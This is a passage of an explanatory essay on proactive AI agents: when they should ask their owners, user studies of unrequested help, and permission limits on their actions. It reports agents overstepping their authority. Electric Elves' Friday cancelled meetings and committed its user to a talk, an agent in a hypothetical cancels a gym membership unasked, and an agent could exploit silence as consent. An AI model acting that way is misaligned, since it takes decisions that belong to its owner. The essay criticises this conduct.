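| GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 24.9% | 88.6% |
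| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.1% | 32.0% | 26.5% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7% | 23.2% | 26.5% | 93.0% |

The models could do the later tasks when they knew the preference, but they rarely found it out. Even with the reminder, six of the eight asked about lasting preferences in at most one session in seven. Making them ask more often didn't solve the problem, because most of their questions didn't reveal a preference. When Opus 4.7 had to ask in every session, it put roughly 29 questions to each user and learned about two of their 14 preferences. At 13 questions per preference, the answer has to be useful many times to justify the interruptions. An agent might use a dislike of crowds that often, but probably not a preference for firm pillows.

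The test is hard partly because Wu and colleagues wrote the everyday tasks without reference to the hidden preferences, and for 28% of the preferences no earlier task involved the relevant kind of action. A sensible question could also count as a miss if its answer wasn't on the list. Unlike real users, the simulated user never volunteered a preference, changed its mind, gave a vague answer or got tired of questions. The results are good evidence that these models seldom learn unstated preferences by asking, though newer models may well ask better questions. They can't establish how many questions a real owner would tolerate.

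### Looking for the answer before asking

Some questions are bad because the agent could have found the answer itself. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer who wants the boots in a pending order changed to size 8. The customer gives a name and postcode but can't remember the email address or order number. One agent asked for the missing details 16 times and never changed the boots. Another used the name and postcode to find the account, then the order, then boots of the right size and material.

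The second agent used a model with 8 billion parameters that Levy and colleagues had trained to choose better questions. They stopped recorded runs partway, tried eight alternative questions and continued each run to see what followed. The model learned to prefer the questions that led to more of the necessary evidence. In training, these questions were mostly document searches, not messages to a person. On one set of questions that need several linked facts, the trained model found 89.5% of the required evidence, and the untrained model found 78.3% with the same number of searches.

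The researchers then put the model into a customer-service agent without further training. It completed 34% and 32% of 25 retail tasks under two versions of the prompt, up from 13% and 12%, and asked roughly 1.3 fewer questions per conversation. A model 15 times larger completed 17% and 19%, and its simulated customers had to send more follow-up messages. The gains were smaller on 17 airline tasks, where the trained model did not clearly outperform the larger one.

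Two-thirds of the retail tasks still failed, and the trained model and its main rivals are far weaker than the leading models, so these results are poor evidence about the best agents. They do show that an agent can ask less and accomplish more. Judging the questions themselves is harder. Two people who compared pairs of candidate questions agreed on which was better only 68% of the time, when chance would give about 50%.

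Searching also takes time and may fail. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, calculate how quickly an agent should lose hope. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is somewhere in the records, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability:

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ]

If *p* is 60% and α is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. That chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. At some point asking becomes the better choice.

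The agent can keep working while it waits. In Wang and colleagues' model, it can do other parts of the job, or keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Other work can even be a reason to ask earlier, because the owner may reply before that work is finished. When several agents share one owner, a needless question from one can delay an answer that another needs. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for such delays cut total costs by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. But Wang and colleagues assume that the owner's answers are always right and that the owner eventually becomes available.

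### Electric Elves and the meeting that nobody confirmed

A research group at the University of Southern California built a team of office agents called Electric Elves and learned from using it what happens when the person doesn't become available in time. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) describes almost a dozen agents that ran continuously for seven months. Each person had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk and order lunch. It reached its user through a desktop computer, a mobile phone or a Palm handheld, sometimes with a GPS device attached.

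*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes the problems with Friday's original design. Friday learned from its user's past answers what to do in each situation and when to leave the decision to the user. If it had learned to ask, it waited however long the user took to answer. Colleagues would arrive for a meeting and sit there while Friday waited to hear whether its user was coming.

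The group added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. This reduced the waiting, but the new version made some memorable mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
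- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, again after the time limit had passed.

The time limit was a poor remedy because Friday had asked when it was not a good judge of the decision, and five minutes without an answer did not improve its judgment. The repeated delays had a different cause. Each one looked reasonable alone, but Friday did not consider how annoying they would be together.

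### Planning to ask, wait, buy time and act

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence. Friday might ask its user, wait, move the meeting back 15 minutes, wait again and finally decide. To compare sequences, they consider how good each party's decision would be, how soon the user is likely to reply, how much waiting costs everyone else, and what it costs to buy time. For the plan "ask, then decide at time *T* if there is no reply", the expected utility is:

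EU = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) × [*Q*ᵤₛₑᵣ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *P*(no reply by *T*) × [*Q*ₐ₉ₑₙₜ − *W*(*T*)]

*P*(*t*) describes when the reply is likely to arrive, the two *Q* terms are the quality of each party's decision, and *W*(*t*) is the loss from waiting until *t*. The integral covers replies that arrive in time, and the last term covers the case where none does.

Users at their desks replied in about five minutes on average, and users with a Palm took about an hour. Suppose a user's answer would improve the decision by 6. One more minute of waiting is worth about 6/5 = 1.2 if the user is at a desk, but only 6/60 = 0.1 if they are out with a Palm. If each minute of waiting does 0.5 of harm before the meeting and 3 once colleagues are sitting in the room, Friday should wait for the user at the desk until the meeting is due to begin, then decide without an answer. It shouldn't wait at all for the user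 who is out. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes would give the user at the desk more time to reply while waiting still does less harm. That is worth a little over 3, so Friday should postpone only if the harm to everyone else is smaller than that.

Scerri and colleagues' own estimates show how much the best plan depends on where the user is:

| Situation | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
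|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The implausibly large losses come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. In the large meeting, asking someone who is away doesn't help, because they are unlikely to answer soon enough.

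The new Friday calculated a plan covering about 2,800 possible states for each meeting, which combined details such as the time, the user's location and any earlier delays. The plan heavily penalised wrongly cancelling a meeting, and Friday could never postpone one more than three times. Users could also set rules that the planner could not override. Some users prohibited their Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others made it ask before acting in certain situations. The planner also avoided any step that might later leave it with no permitted move.

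Between June and December 2000, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings for ten users. Scerri and colleagues report that Friday never repeated the four kinds of mistake after the change. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is encouraging evidence from real use, which the 2026 tests lack. However, the users belonged to the group that built the system, and there was no comparison group. Some users also adapted to their agents by arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

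The full planner wasn't always necessary. Choosing a presenter for research meetings involved nearly the same circumstances each week. The researchers replaced the planner with three lines of code that waited for the human leader and then decided. This code closed the bidding at almost the same time as the planner had.

### What the agent may do after silence

Suppose the owner hasn't answered the question about the hotel by the evening, when the cheap rate expires. There is a 60% chance that they haven't seen it. If they have seen it, they would have said yes 70% of the time if they liked the idea, and no 90% of the time if they didn't. The probability of silence is then 72% if they want the switch (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) and 64% if they don't (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1). The agent should update its estimate that the switch is wanted to:

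0.7 × 0.72 / (0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.64) = 72%

Before asking, the agent estimated a 70% chance that the owner would approve. Silence is very weak evidence of approval when the owner is most likely busy or asleep.

A stronger reason not to treat silence as consent is that the owner has to give permission, and an owner who hasn't read a message hasn't given any. Treating silence as consent would also reward an agent for asking when the owner is unlikely to answer. An agent trying to finish as many errands as possible could send its requests at three in the morning with a one-hour deadline, and nearly all of them would count as approved.

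Some developers already build systems that don't treat silence as approval. In *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across devices, an expired question or an unavailable channel "is not approval". *AutoSwarm* (2026), which coordinates groups of agents, keeps an unanswered question open and passes it to a supervisor, without marking the missing result as accepted. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a scientific agent that never approves its own permission requests or high-risk confirmations, even at its most independent setting. The agent also rejects ambiguous replies, because wrongly accepting one can do more harm than asking again.

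If no answer comes by the deadline, a sound default is for the agent to do the best thing it already had permission to do before it asked. If the owner had allowed it to change hotel bookings, it was asking only about their preference, so it can act on its best estimate. With these numbers, it would switch. If the owner had never allowed it to change bookings, it was asking for permission, so it should leave the booking alone even though switching has the higher expected utility.

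Leaving things alone can also do harm, as Friday's colleagues found while they sat in the meeting room. The agent should therefore look for permitted ways to get more time, such as asking the hotel to hold the rate until noon, or contact someone else with the authority to decide. Better still, the owner can settle the matter in advance with an instruction such as "if I haven't replied by six, take the cheaper room as long as it's refundable". The agent then has the owner's permission to act at six, given while the owner was available to think about it.

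## How people respond to help they did not request

The invoice and hotel examples used invented values for welcome help, needless questions and delay. Trials of unrequested help can replace some of those guesses with measurements. The best trials come from programming, where researchers can count finished work and log what someone was doing when a suggestion appeared.

### More finished work, with and without the annoyance

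In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) recruited 65 students who could program in Python. Each student worked, in random order, for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions unasked. The tasks included adding features to an online shop's code and handling data with an unfamiliar package. Suggestions appeared as one-line summaries, which the student could open, copy or ignore.

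The researchers divided the students among three versions of the proactive assistant. The standard version offered three suggestions when a student paused, but waited at least 20 seconds between offers. Another version added a button that previewed a suggestion inside the student's code. The third, persistent version cut the wait to five seconds and offered five suggestions at a time.

| Version | Gain in test cases passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
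|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.0% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

All three gains were statistically significant, but their standard errors were between five and six points, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The drop in preference for the persistent version is much harder to attribute to chance. Students called that version "distracting" and "annoying". They opened more suggestions per task than students with the standard version (9.5 compared with 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 compared with 3.1), although these differences were not significant.

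The comparison was uneven because the proactive assistant could see the student's code and the ordinary chat assistant couldn't. One student called the ordinary assistant "pretty useless" for that reason. Some of the gain may therefore have come from access to the code rather than from the assistant's initiative. A fairer comparison would have used an assistant that could read the code but responded only when asked.

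Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, came closer to that comparison. They had 18 programmers complete three Python tasks, using a different assistant for each task. One assistant responded only to prompts and to comments in the code. Another also started conversations and edited the code without being asked. The third did the same, but showed a cursor where it was working and let the programmer discuss particular lines in separate threads. The programmers rated all three assistants similarly on how aware the assistant was of what the programmer was doing.

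| | Responds when asked | Takes the initiative | Takes the initiative and shows its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Programmer's awareness of what the AI was doing (1 to 7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Seconds spent interpreting each AI response | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |

Tasks took 16 minutes 46 seconds on average. Times didn't differ significantly between the assistants, though several programmers felt more efficient with the proactive ones. Pu and colleagues conclude that the cursor and threads reduced disruption. Some programmers said the same in interviews, but the two proactive assistants' disruption ratings didn't differ significantly.

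Students got more done with unrequested help. Programmers in a smaller study did not finish any sooner, but its 18 participants were too few to rule out a modest gain. The most obvious difference between the studies is that the students' ordinary assistant could not see their work, so I expect the true benefit of initiative to be smaller than 12% to 18%.

### After a commit or in the middle of a task

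Professional developers doing their own work responded very differently to unrequested help depending on what they had just done. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an assistant over five working days in a programming editor made by JetBrains. JetBrains supported the study and employs its two lead researchers. The assistant showed a small notice offering to improve the code, and the developer could open the suggestion, dismiss it or ignore it.

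Of the 229 notices, 155 came just after a commit, which saves a finished piece of work to the project's history. Developers opened 52% of these and 46% of the 35 notices that followed a vague request to the AI. When they had just rejected an edit by the AI, they opened only 31% of 39 notices and dismissed 62%. One developer said those notices felt "like advertisement".

This fits the laboratory finding that interruptions do less harm at natural pauses, but timing probably isn't the whole explanation. Someone who has just rejected an AI's edit has a new reason to doubt its next suggestion, whenever it arrives. Developers also don't necessarily use the suggestions they open. Only 27% of the 15 developers who completed the final survey rated the suggestions as reliable.

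Pu and colleagues found a similar pattern. Programmers used 53% of 398 unrequested interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They responded best after changing several lines or running the program. Disruptions occurred in about 5% of all interactions while programmers were writing planned code, and in under 2% while they were debugging.

Studies have found different reactions to help offered during pauses in typing. Pu and colleagues had their assistant treat a long pause as a sign of low mental effort, but programmers said they were often thinking hard at those moments and wanted to be left alone. Chen and colleagues used a five-second pause as their cue, and nearly all the students with the standard version liked it. A likely reason is that Chen's assistant showed a folded one-line summary, which is easier to ignore while thinking than the messages and code edits from Pu's assistant.

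### Letting chance decide when to prompt

An agent's records can't show what would have happened if it had stayed silent. If people walk more after an app's reminders, the app may have sent them when people were about to walk anyway. A micro-randomised trial removes this problem by having the system randomly decide whether to prompt at each decision point, which may happen hundreds of times for one person. Because only chance determines which moments get a prompt, the difference in what people do afterwards estimates the prompt's effect.

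Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, explain the method using HeartSteps, a phone app that encouraged inactive adults to move more. Five times a day for 42 days, the app randomly chose whether to send a walking suggestion (30% probability), a suggestion to stretch or move briefly (30%), or nothing (40%). It skipped this random choice when a suggestion would be unsafe or pointless, such as when the person was driving or already walking. A wristband counted steps over the 30 minutes after each choice.

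The effect of a suggestion at decision point *t* is:

β(*t*) = E[E(*Y*ₜ₊₁ | *A*ₜ = 1, *H*ₜ, *I*ₜ = 1) − E(*Y*ₜ₊₁ | *A*ₜ = 0, *H*ₜ, *I*ₜ = 1) | *I*ₜ = 1]

*Y*ₜ₊₁ is the step count that follows, on a logarithmic scale. *A*ₜ is 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if it doesn't, *H*ₜ is everything recorded about the person up to then, and *I*ₜ is 1 when a suggestion would be appropriate. The formula averages over people's actual histories, including earlier suggestions, so it gives the effect of one more suggestion on someone who is used to getting them, which is the effect that matters for an always-on agent.

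*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports the trial's main results. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that 44 adults took part and 37 completed the trial.

| Suggestion | Extra steps in 30 minutes, six-week average | Extra steps at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind | 35 (14%) | 167 (66%) |
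| Walking | 59 (24%) | 271 (107%) |
| Stretching or brief movement | No detectable effect | Not reported |

The average effect of 14% fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), but the effect of walking suggestions alone was significant. People were available at about 80% of decision points, so they received roughly 2.4 suggestions a day (5 × 0.8 × 0.6). At 35 steps each, that makes a modest total of about 84 extra steps a day.

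### How the effect faded

Qian and colleagues modelled the decline as a straight line on the logarithmic scale. If *d* is the number of days since the trial began, the effect of a suggestion is:

*e*^(0.507 − 0.018*d*) − 1

The formula gives an effect of 66% on the first day, 16% on day 21 and zero around day 29. After that it implies that suggestions made people walk less, but this is more likely a result of fitting a straight line to the data than a real effect. By this formula, a one-week trial would have found an average effect of about 57%, roughly four times the six-week figure. The programming studies lasted either about an hour or five days.

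Yu and Qian (2024), in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, analyzed the same trial minute by minute. People began to respond about ten minutes after a suggestion, and most of the effect was gone after 30 to 40 minutes. Suggestions worked better on weekdays and when people had recently been sitting still. The effect of the stretching suggestions faded especially fast. Yu and Qian suspect that people got used to them and that more varied messages might help. An agent could use results like these to send fewer messages at better moments, although 37 people is a small sample for such detailed findings.

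The suggestions may not have changed people's habits. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) found that suggestions sent in the first five weeks had no detectable average effect on daily steps in week six. Those sent at the very beginning may have had a lasting effect, with an estimated gain of 344 steps a day that week.

In another micro-randomised trial, *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, tailored notifications to people with high blood pressure did not increase their short-term activity or reduce the salt they ate. The notifications did get people to use the app more, so they would have looked like a clear success if the developers had measured only visits to the app. The researchers think this extra use may have contributed to longer-term improvements.

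People also gradually stop using such apps. *Acceptability of the content and functionality of a just-in-time adaptive intervention* describes a 28-day trial of an app for people with gambling problems, in which the share using it each week fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Some may have left because they no longer needed help, so the figure doesn't measure dislike. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* sets out a year-long version of HeartSteps, whose length is much better suited to studying a product that people are meant to leave running.

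### Assistants that stay on all day

Newer assistants are closer to the products on sale, but most trials of them are small and lack a comparison group. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant developed at NVIDIA that watches the screen and learns when its user wants help. Ten people used it for a week, and NVIDIA reports that the average F1 score for its decisions about when to help rose from 0.20 to 0.52.

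Coco looks back through its records for needs it missed while staying silent, using signs such as the user repeating an operation, getting stuck or calling on an AI. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these signs suggest possible needs, not confirmed preferences. The rise in F1 is encouraging evidence that a week of feedback can improve timing, but F1 doesn't measure whether the ten people got more done.

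Records from an AI companion, a chatbot meant for ongoing personal conversation, suggest that users often don't answer unprompted messages, even when the software is very selective about sending them. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), the software generated 56,289 candidate thoughts and expressed only 441 of them unprompted. Users replied within an hour to 22.4% of the unprompted messages in the conversation log, compared with 72.6% of the chatbot's replies to users' own messages. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because someone who has just written to a chatbot is already using it. A message can also be welcome without needing an answer.

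People sometimes complain that unrequested help is too long. *Pro²Assist* (2026) tested augmented-reality glasses that guide people through practical tasks. Of 20 users, 11 found the glasses minimally intrusive and four found the help somewhat long or excessive. Most of those four had done the task before. They agreed with the timing and the content but wanted fewer words.

One study suggests that an always-on agent can become more useful with time, the opposite of what happened in HeartSteps. *VisionClaw* (2026) followed people who wore smart glasses connected to such an agent. At first they mostly asked about topics like the weather and the news. Weeks later, when the agent had more memories and was connected to more services, they were getting briefings before meetings that drew on their calendar, email and lab notes. But much of the increase was in help people asked for, so they may value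 an agent's memory more each week and still get tired of its suggestions.

### What people say they would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. People were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than those involving mental health, physical health or their profession.

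Willingness was higher among people who trusted the agent, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money. It was lower when people thought automation would take away some of the fulfilment of doing the task themselves. Privacy worries varied a good deal between areas but did not predict willingness once the researchers had accounted for the other factors. In written answers, people often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept some involvement or the final say.

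These are opinions about imagined situations, and they concern delegation more than initiative. Someone might gladly tell an agent to book a flight but be alarmed if it booked one unasked. People may also accept more than one level of autonomy for the same task. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), people chose how much autonomy an in-car agent should have for each of 14 functions, and could pick several levels. Only 30 of 1,764 answers skipped a level between those chosen, so people who accepted more than one level usually accepted a continuous range. An agent may therefore have some room for error before it does more, or less, than its owner will tolerate.

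### Control and understanding

People can finish more work and still feel that it is less their own. In the study by Pu and colleagues, half of the 18 programmers came to rely on the AI to write the code while they reviewed it. Some were happy to spend their time on design instead. Six worried about relying on the AI too much, and one felt they were "fighting against the AI" over how to do the task. Another said that "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt".

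*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) draws on research about how people help one another to explain why unrequested help may hurt even when it is useful. Such help can imply that the helper doubts the other person's competence. Earlier studies that the paper reviews found that this threat was greater when the helper had higher status, and that it made people less willing to accept help. An assistant that fixes a programmer's mistake before they notice it could easily have the same effect.

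The evidence on understanding is weaker because it is mostly self-reported. Several programmers told Pu and colleagues that they understood the finished code less well and worried about maintaining it. Response times are ambiguous evidence of understanding. Kuo and colleagues found that developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to suggestions in chats the assistant had started, and 101 seconds in chats they had started themselves. The researchers take this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to absorb. But 42% of the suggestions in developer-started chats were example code, which takes longer to adapt, compared with 15% in assistant-started chats. Developers may also have checked the unrequested suggestions less carefully. A better test would be to have programmers explain or change the code a week later without the assistant.

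Many of the complaints were about not being able to choose when help arrived. Students in the study by Chen and colleagues asked for a way to turn suggestions off or change how often they came. One programmer told Pu and colleagues that they already switched Copilot off to concentrate and on when they needed ideas.

It is harder to judge whether people would leave a proactive feature on for months. In the JetBrains study, active users fell from 18 to eight by the fifth day. Kuo and colleagues stress that eight people chose to continue after the study, and that developers kept opening suggestions at a steady rate. But the people who remained were probably the keenest, so a steady rate among them could hide falling interest in the original group.

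### Whether disliked help can be worth having

A defender of persistent agents could reply that users' annoyance is a poor guide to an agent's value. Students passed more tests with the persistent assistant than with ordinary chat, though fewer than half of them liked it. Wheeler and colleagues cite earlier research in which features that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance but made the AI less convenient or satisfying to use. An agent that avoided everything its owner disliked might drop some of its most useful interruptions.

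The reply is right that dislike doesn't prove help is worthless, but this gives little support to the persistent assistant. Its extra interruptions annoyed people and showed no sign of added benefit. The standard version produced at least as large a gain, and 90% of students preferred it to ordinary chat.

People also lose the benefit of help they dislike when they switch it off. Suppose both versions raise output by 12%, and everyone who prefers ordinary chat turns the suggestions off, leaving 90% of people using the standard version and 47% using the persistent one. The average gain among everyone offered each version is then 10.8% for the standard version (0.9 × 12%) and 5.6% for the persistent one (0.47 × 12%). A vendor could prevent this by making the feature hard to turn off, but the people who disliked it would then be annoyed by it every day.

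The defence is stronger when a person has chosen a goal that they tend to neglect. HeartSteps users picked the times at which suggestions could arrive, and someone who wants to walk more may later be glad of a reminder that irritated them when it arrived. The defence is also strong when one message prevents a large loss, as with the $90 coat on sale for $9. In both cases the owner can judge the interruption afterwards, so an agent could show its owner each month what its messages achieved and ask which kinds to keep. If the owner has seen the results and still wants the messages to stop, the vendor has no good reason to keep sending them.

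## Which actions an agent may take on its own

Suppose an agent notices that its owner pays $60 a month for a gym membership but hasn't gone since March. It writes to the gym in the owner's name and cancels the membership. The owner is delighted, as the agent predicted, but the decision still belonged to the owner.

This objection is about who decides, which is hard to express in the expected-utility rule. A designer could lower the value of acting for owners who resent being bypassed, but this owner doesn't mind. People often keep a membership for reasons that never appear in their email, such as a knee operation or a fee for rejoining. Even an owner with no such reason needs to know what an agent will do with their mailbox before giving it access. They can't know that if the only limit is the agent's guess about what they would like. Ben Shneiderman's case against agents in the 1990s also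 rested on predictability, which matters more now that software can end a contract.

### Two filters before the comparison

Tang and colleagues have the agent draw up a list of admissible actions first, and compare benefits only within that list. In symbols, with the notation slightly simplified, the list is:

*A*ₐ𝒹ₘ(*b*, κ) = { *a* : *a* ∈ *A*ₚₑᵣₘ(κ) and Pr[*L*(*s*, *a*) > *H*] ≤ ε }

κ is the permission ledger, a record of what the owner has allowed, and *A*ₚₑᵣₘ(κ) is the set of actions it permits. *L*(*s*, *a*) is the severe loss that action *a* would cause if the world were in state *s*, and *H* is the level above which a loss is unacceptable. The agent doesn't know the true state, so it uses its beliefs, *b*, to work out the probability of an unacceptable loss. ε is the highest such probability that the designer will tolerate.

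The agent first checks each possible action against a ledger of permissions. Each entry records what the agent may act on, for what purpose, in what way and until when. For example, an owner might let the agent send price-match claims to shops until the end of the year. That permission covers the refund request for the television but not the letter to the gym, although both are short emails that would save the owner money. If the agent can't tell whether it has permission, it must treat an outside action as forbidden. It may always stay silent, and it may also be allowed to ask for permission.

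The second filter applies to actions that the owner has permitted. Suppose the agent may pay builders' invoices, and one arrives for $4,000 with new bank details. The agent estimates a 3% chance of fraud, and the builder will charge a $150 late fee if the agent doesn't pay tonight. The expected loss from paying is $120 (0.03 × $4,000), less than the late fee, so on expected cost alone the agent should pay. But if the designer has set *H* at $1,000 and ε at 1%, the filter removes the payment, because a 3% chance of losing $4,000 is too high. The agent can still prepare the payment and ask the owner to check the bank details. Tang and colleagues call this kind of step down from acting to assisting or asking "progressive autonomy".

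The second filter depends on the agent's own estimate of the chance of fraud, so the payment would have passed if the agent had put that chance at 0.5%. The ledger avoids this weakness because a badly calibrated agent that misjudges the builder's email still can't change what its owner has allowed.

### Treating overreach as a cost instead

Tang and colleagues take unauthorised actions off the list rather than leaving them on it and subtracting a penalty from their utility. With any finite penalty, the agent would still overreach when the benefit seemed large enough. They do allow trade-offs between benefits and ordinary drawbacks such as interruption, but can also limit the total of those drawbacks over time.

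A practical argument for the filter is that an agent's estimates contain errors, and a penalty lets the largest ones through. Suppose the penalty is 50 points, and over a year the agent considers 1,000 unauthorised actions that are worth nothing to its owner. Its estimates of their value average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. About six estimates will exceed 50 by chance, and the agent will wrongly take those actions. Raising the penalty to 70 would reduce this to about one wrong action every four years. But real errors probably don't follow a bell curve so closely. An agent that mistakes a client's contract for its owner's may be wrong by far more than 70 points.

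Emergencies provide the best argument for using a penalty instead of a filter. If the online shop lists a $90 coat for $9 while the owner's phone is off, and the agent has no permission to hide the listing, the filter prevents it from acting and the shop loses more than $2,900 by morning. Most shopkeepers would expect an employee to hide the listing and explain later. German and French law even provide for such cases. Under the doctrine of *negotiorum gestio*, someone who manages another person's affairs without authority can recover their expenses if the intervention was justified. However, someone who steps in badly may have to pay for the damage, and an agent has no money of its own to pay with.

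The owner can deal with many emergencies by giving narrow permission in advance, for example to hide any listing priced at less than half its usual price. Restoring the listing takes one click. Advance permission won't help in an emergency that nobody foresaw, so using the filter means accepting some losses. In return, the limits on the agent stay the same however highly it rates an idea. This seems a good trade for an agent that makes thousands of decisions from uncertain estimates.

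The second filter is less absolute than the first, since it allows some chance of severe harm. A designer who sets ε at 1% instead of 0.1% accepts more risk so that the agent can do more useful work. The designer makes this trade-off between benefit and harm once, in advance, and the agent can't change it for an individual case such as a builder's invoice.

### From reading to deleting

Owners can't write a separate rule for every action, so designers group actions by how much harm a mistake could do and how hard the mistake would be to undo. Tang and colleagues distinguish five levels of permission. The examples here apply those levels to the gym.

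| Level | Example | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Search the mailbox for gym receipts | The agent can delete its notes, but it has already seen the receipts |
| Drafting | Leave a cancellation letter in the drafts folder | The owner deletes the letter |
| Reversible changes | Move a gym session on the owner's private calendar | The owner moves it back |
| Messages to other people | Ask the gym about its cancellation terms | The owner can send a correction, but the gym has read the question |
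| Irreversible commitments | Cancel the membership, pay the exit fee, delete the records | The owner needs help from the gym, the bank or a backup, and may not get it |

Some payments and deletions can be undone, so they don't all belong on the bottom row. A bank may reverse a disputed card payment, but it often can't recover a transfer to a fraudster. Many services keep deleted files for some weeks before erasing them. The levels also rank actions by kind rather than by harm. Reading is at the top of the table, but reading someone's medical letters can hurt them more than paying a $5 parking fee.

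Reading can also have effects outside the owner's accounts. An agent that finds a prescription in the mailbox and looks up its price has only read things, but it has revealed the medicine to a search engine. Similarly, a draft is harmless in a private folder, but not in a document that colleagues have open, because they can see it.

The word "reversible" can mislead even when an undo button exists. If the agent moves a meeting with six guests, the calendar may email all of them, and one may book a train before the owner moves it back. The owner also has to notice the mistake in time. Suppose a service keeps deleted files for *D* days, and the owner is equally likely to discover a wrongly deleted file on any day, after an average of *m* days. The chance that they discover it too late is:

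*P*(too late) = *e*^(−*D*/*m*)

With *D* at 30 days, this is 5% if owners take an average of 10 days to notice and 61% if they take 60. So an agent's deletions are more reversible if it reports them in a weekly summary than if it deletes the same files silently.

Small changes that are easy to reverse one at a time can be hard to reverse once they accumulate. An owner can easily restore one paragraph that an agent edited. But if the agent makes 400 edits over a month, mixed in with the owner's own work, restoring the old version would erase the owner's work too. Friday, an office agent, caused the same problem by repeatedly delaying one meeting by five minutes.

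Small risks accumulate as well, and the second filter checks only one action at a time. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a day, each with a 0.1% chance of severe harm. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one severe harm is about 2% in a day and 99.9% in a year:

1 − 0.999⁷³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999

To keep the yearly risk at 1%, each action would need a risk of no more than about one in 726,000, and no agent can estimate probabilities that finely from a mailbox. Most actions carry much less risk than the limit allows, so the real total would be lower. A designer should still limit totals, such as the amount spent in a month or the number of files changed in a day. Tang and colleagues set budgets for interruption, questioning and privacy, and their framework could include budgets for these totals without other changes.

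They also recommend several ways to make actions easier to undo. The agent should show a preview, state what the change will affect, keep a log from which someone can reverse it, and let a person take over. Each step should also be idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. If the software crashes after paying a builder's bill and restarts, the builder is still paid only once. These measures lower the expected harm from a mistake, but they don't give the agent permission to act. Even with a perfect undo log, an agent should not rearrange a filing system that the owner told it to leave alone.

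### People who never agreed to deal with the agent

The owner can give an agent permission to use the owner's accounts but can't consent for the landlord, the builder or the friend whose news is in the mailbox. The first filter therefore gives these people little protection. The second protects them only if the designer counts losses to them in *L* and those losses are severe.

OpenAI gives the example of a dot that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. Suppose this saves the organiser 20 minutes, but the dot messages 12 volunteers, who each take three minutes to reply. The group loses 16 minutes overall, but the organiser sees only the time saved. A filter for severe risks would not catch such a small harm. If several volunteers have their own agents, one conflict could produce dozens of messages without anyone deciding that the shifts were worth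 so much discussion.

OpenAI also describes a dot as "an extension of you", as Reynar notes. That is convenient for the owner, but someone who receives a message from a dot may reasonably think the owner wrote it. They may reveal something they would not have told a company's software, or take offence at wording the owner never saw. An agent should at least make clear when it is writing without the owner's review. It should also use what other people have told the owner only for the purpose at hand. For example, permission to read the owner's mailbox and message colleagues doesn't allow an agent to explain a friend's absence by quoting the friend's diagnosis.

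### Where dots and their rivals draw the line

OpenAI mainly distinguishes between reading information and taking action. A dot's read-only background work, which OpenAI calls proactive research, corresponds to the top level of the table. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations. They can connect to more than 4,000 apps, which gives them many sources to check.

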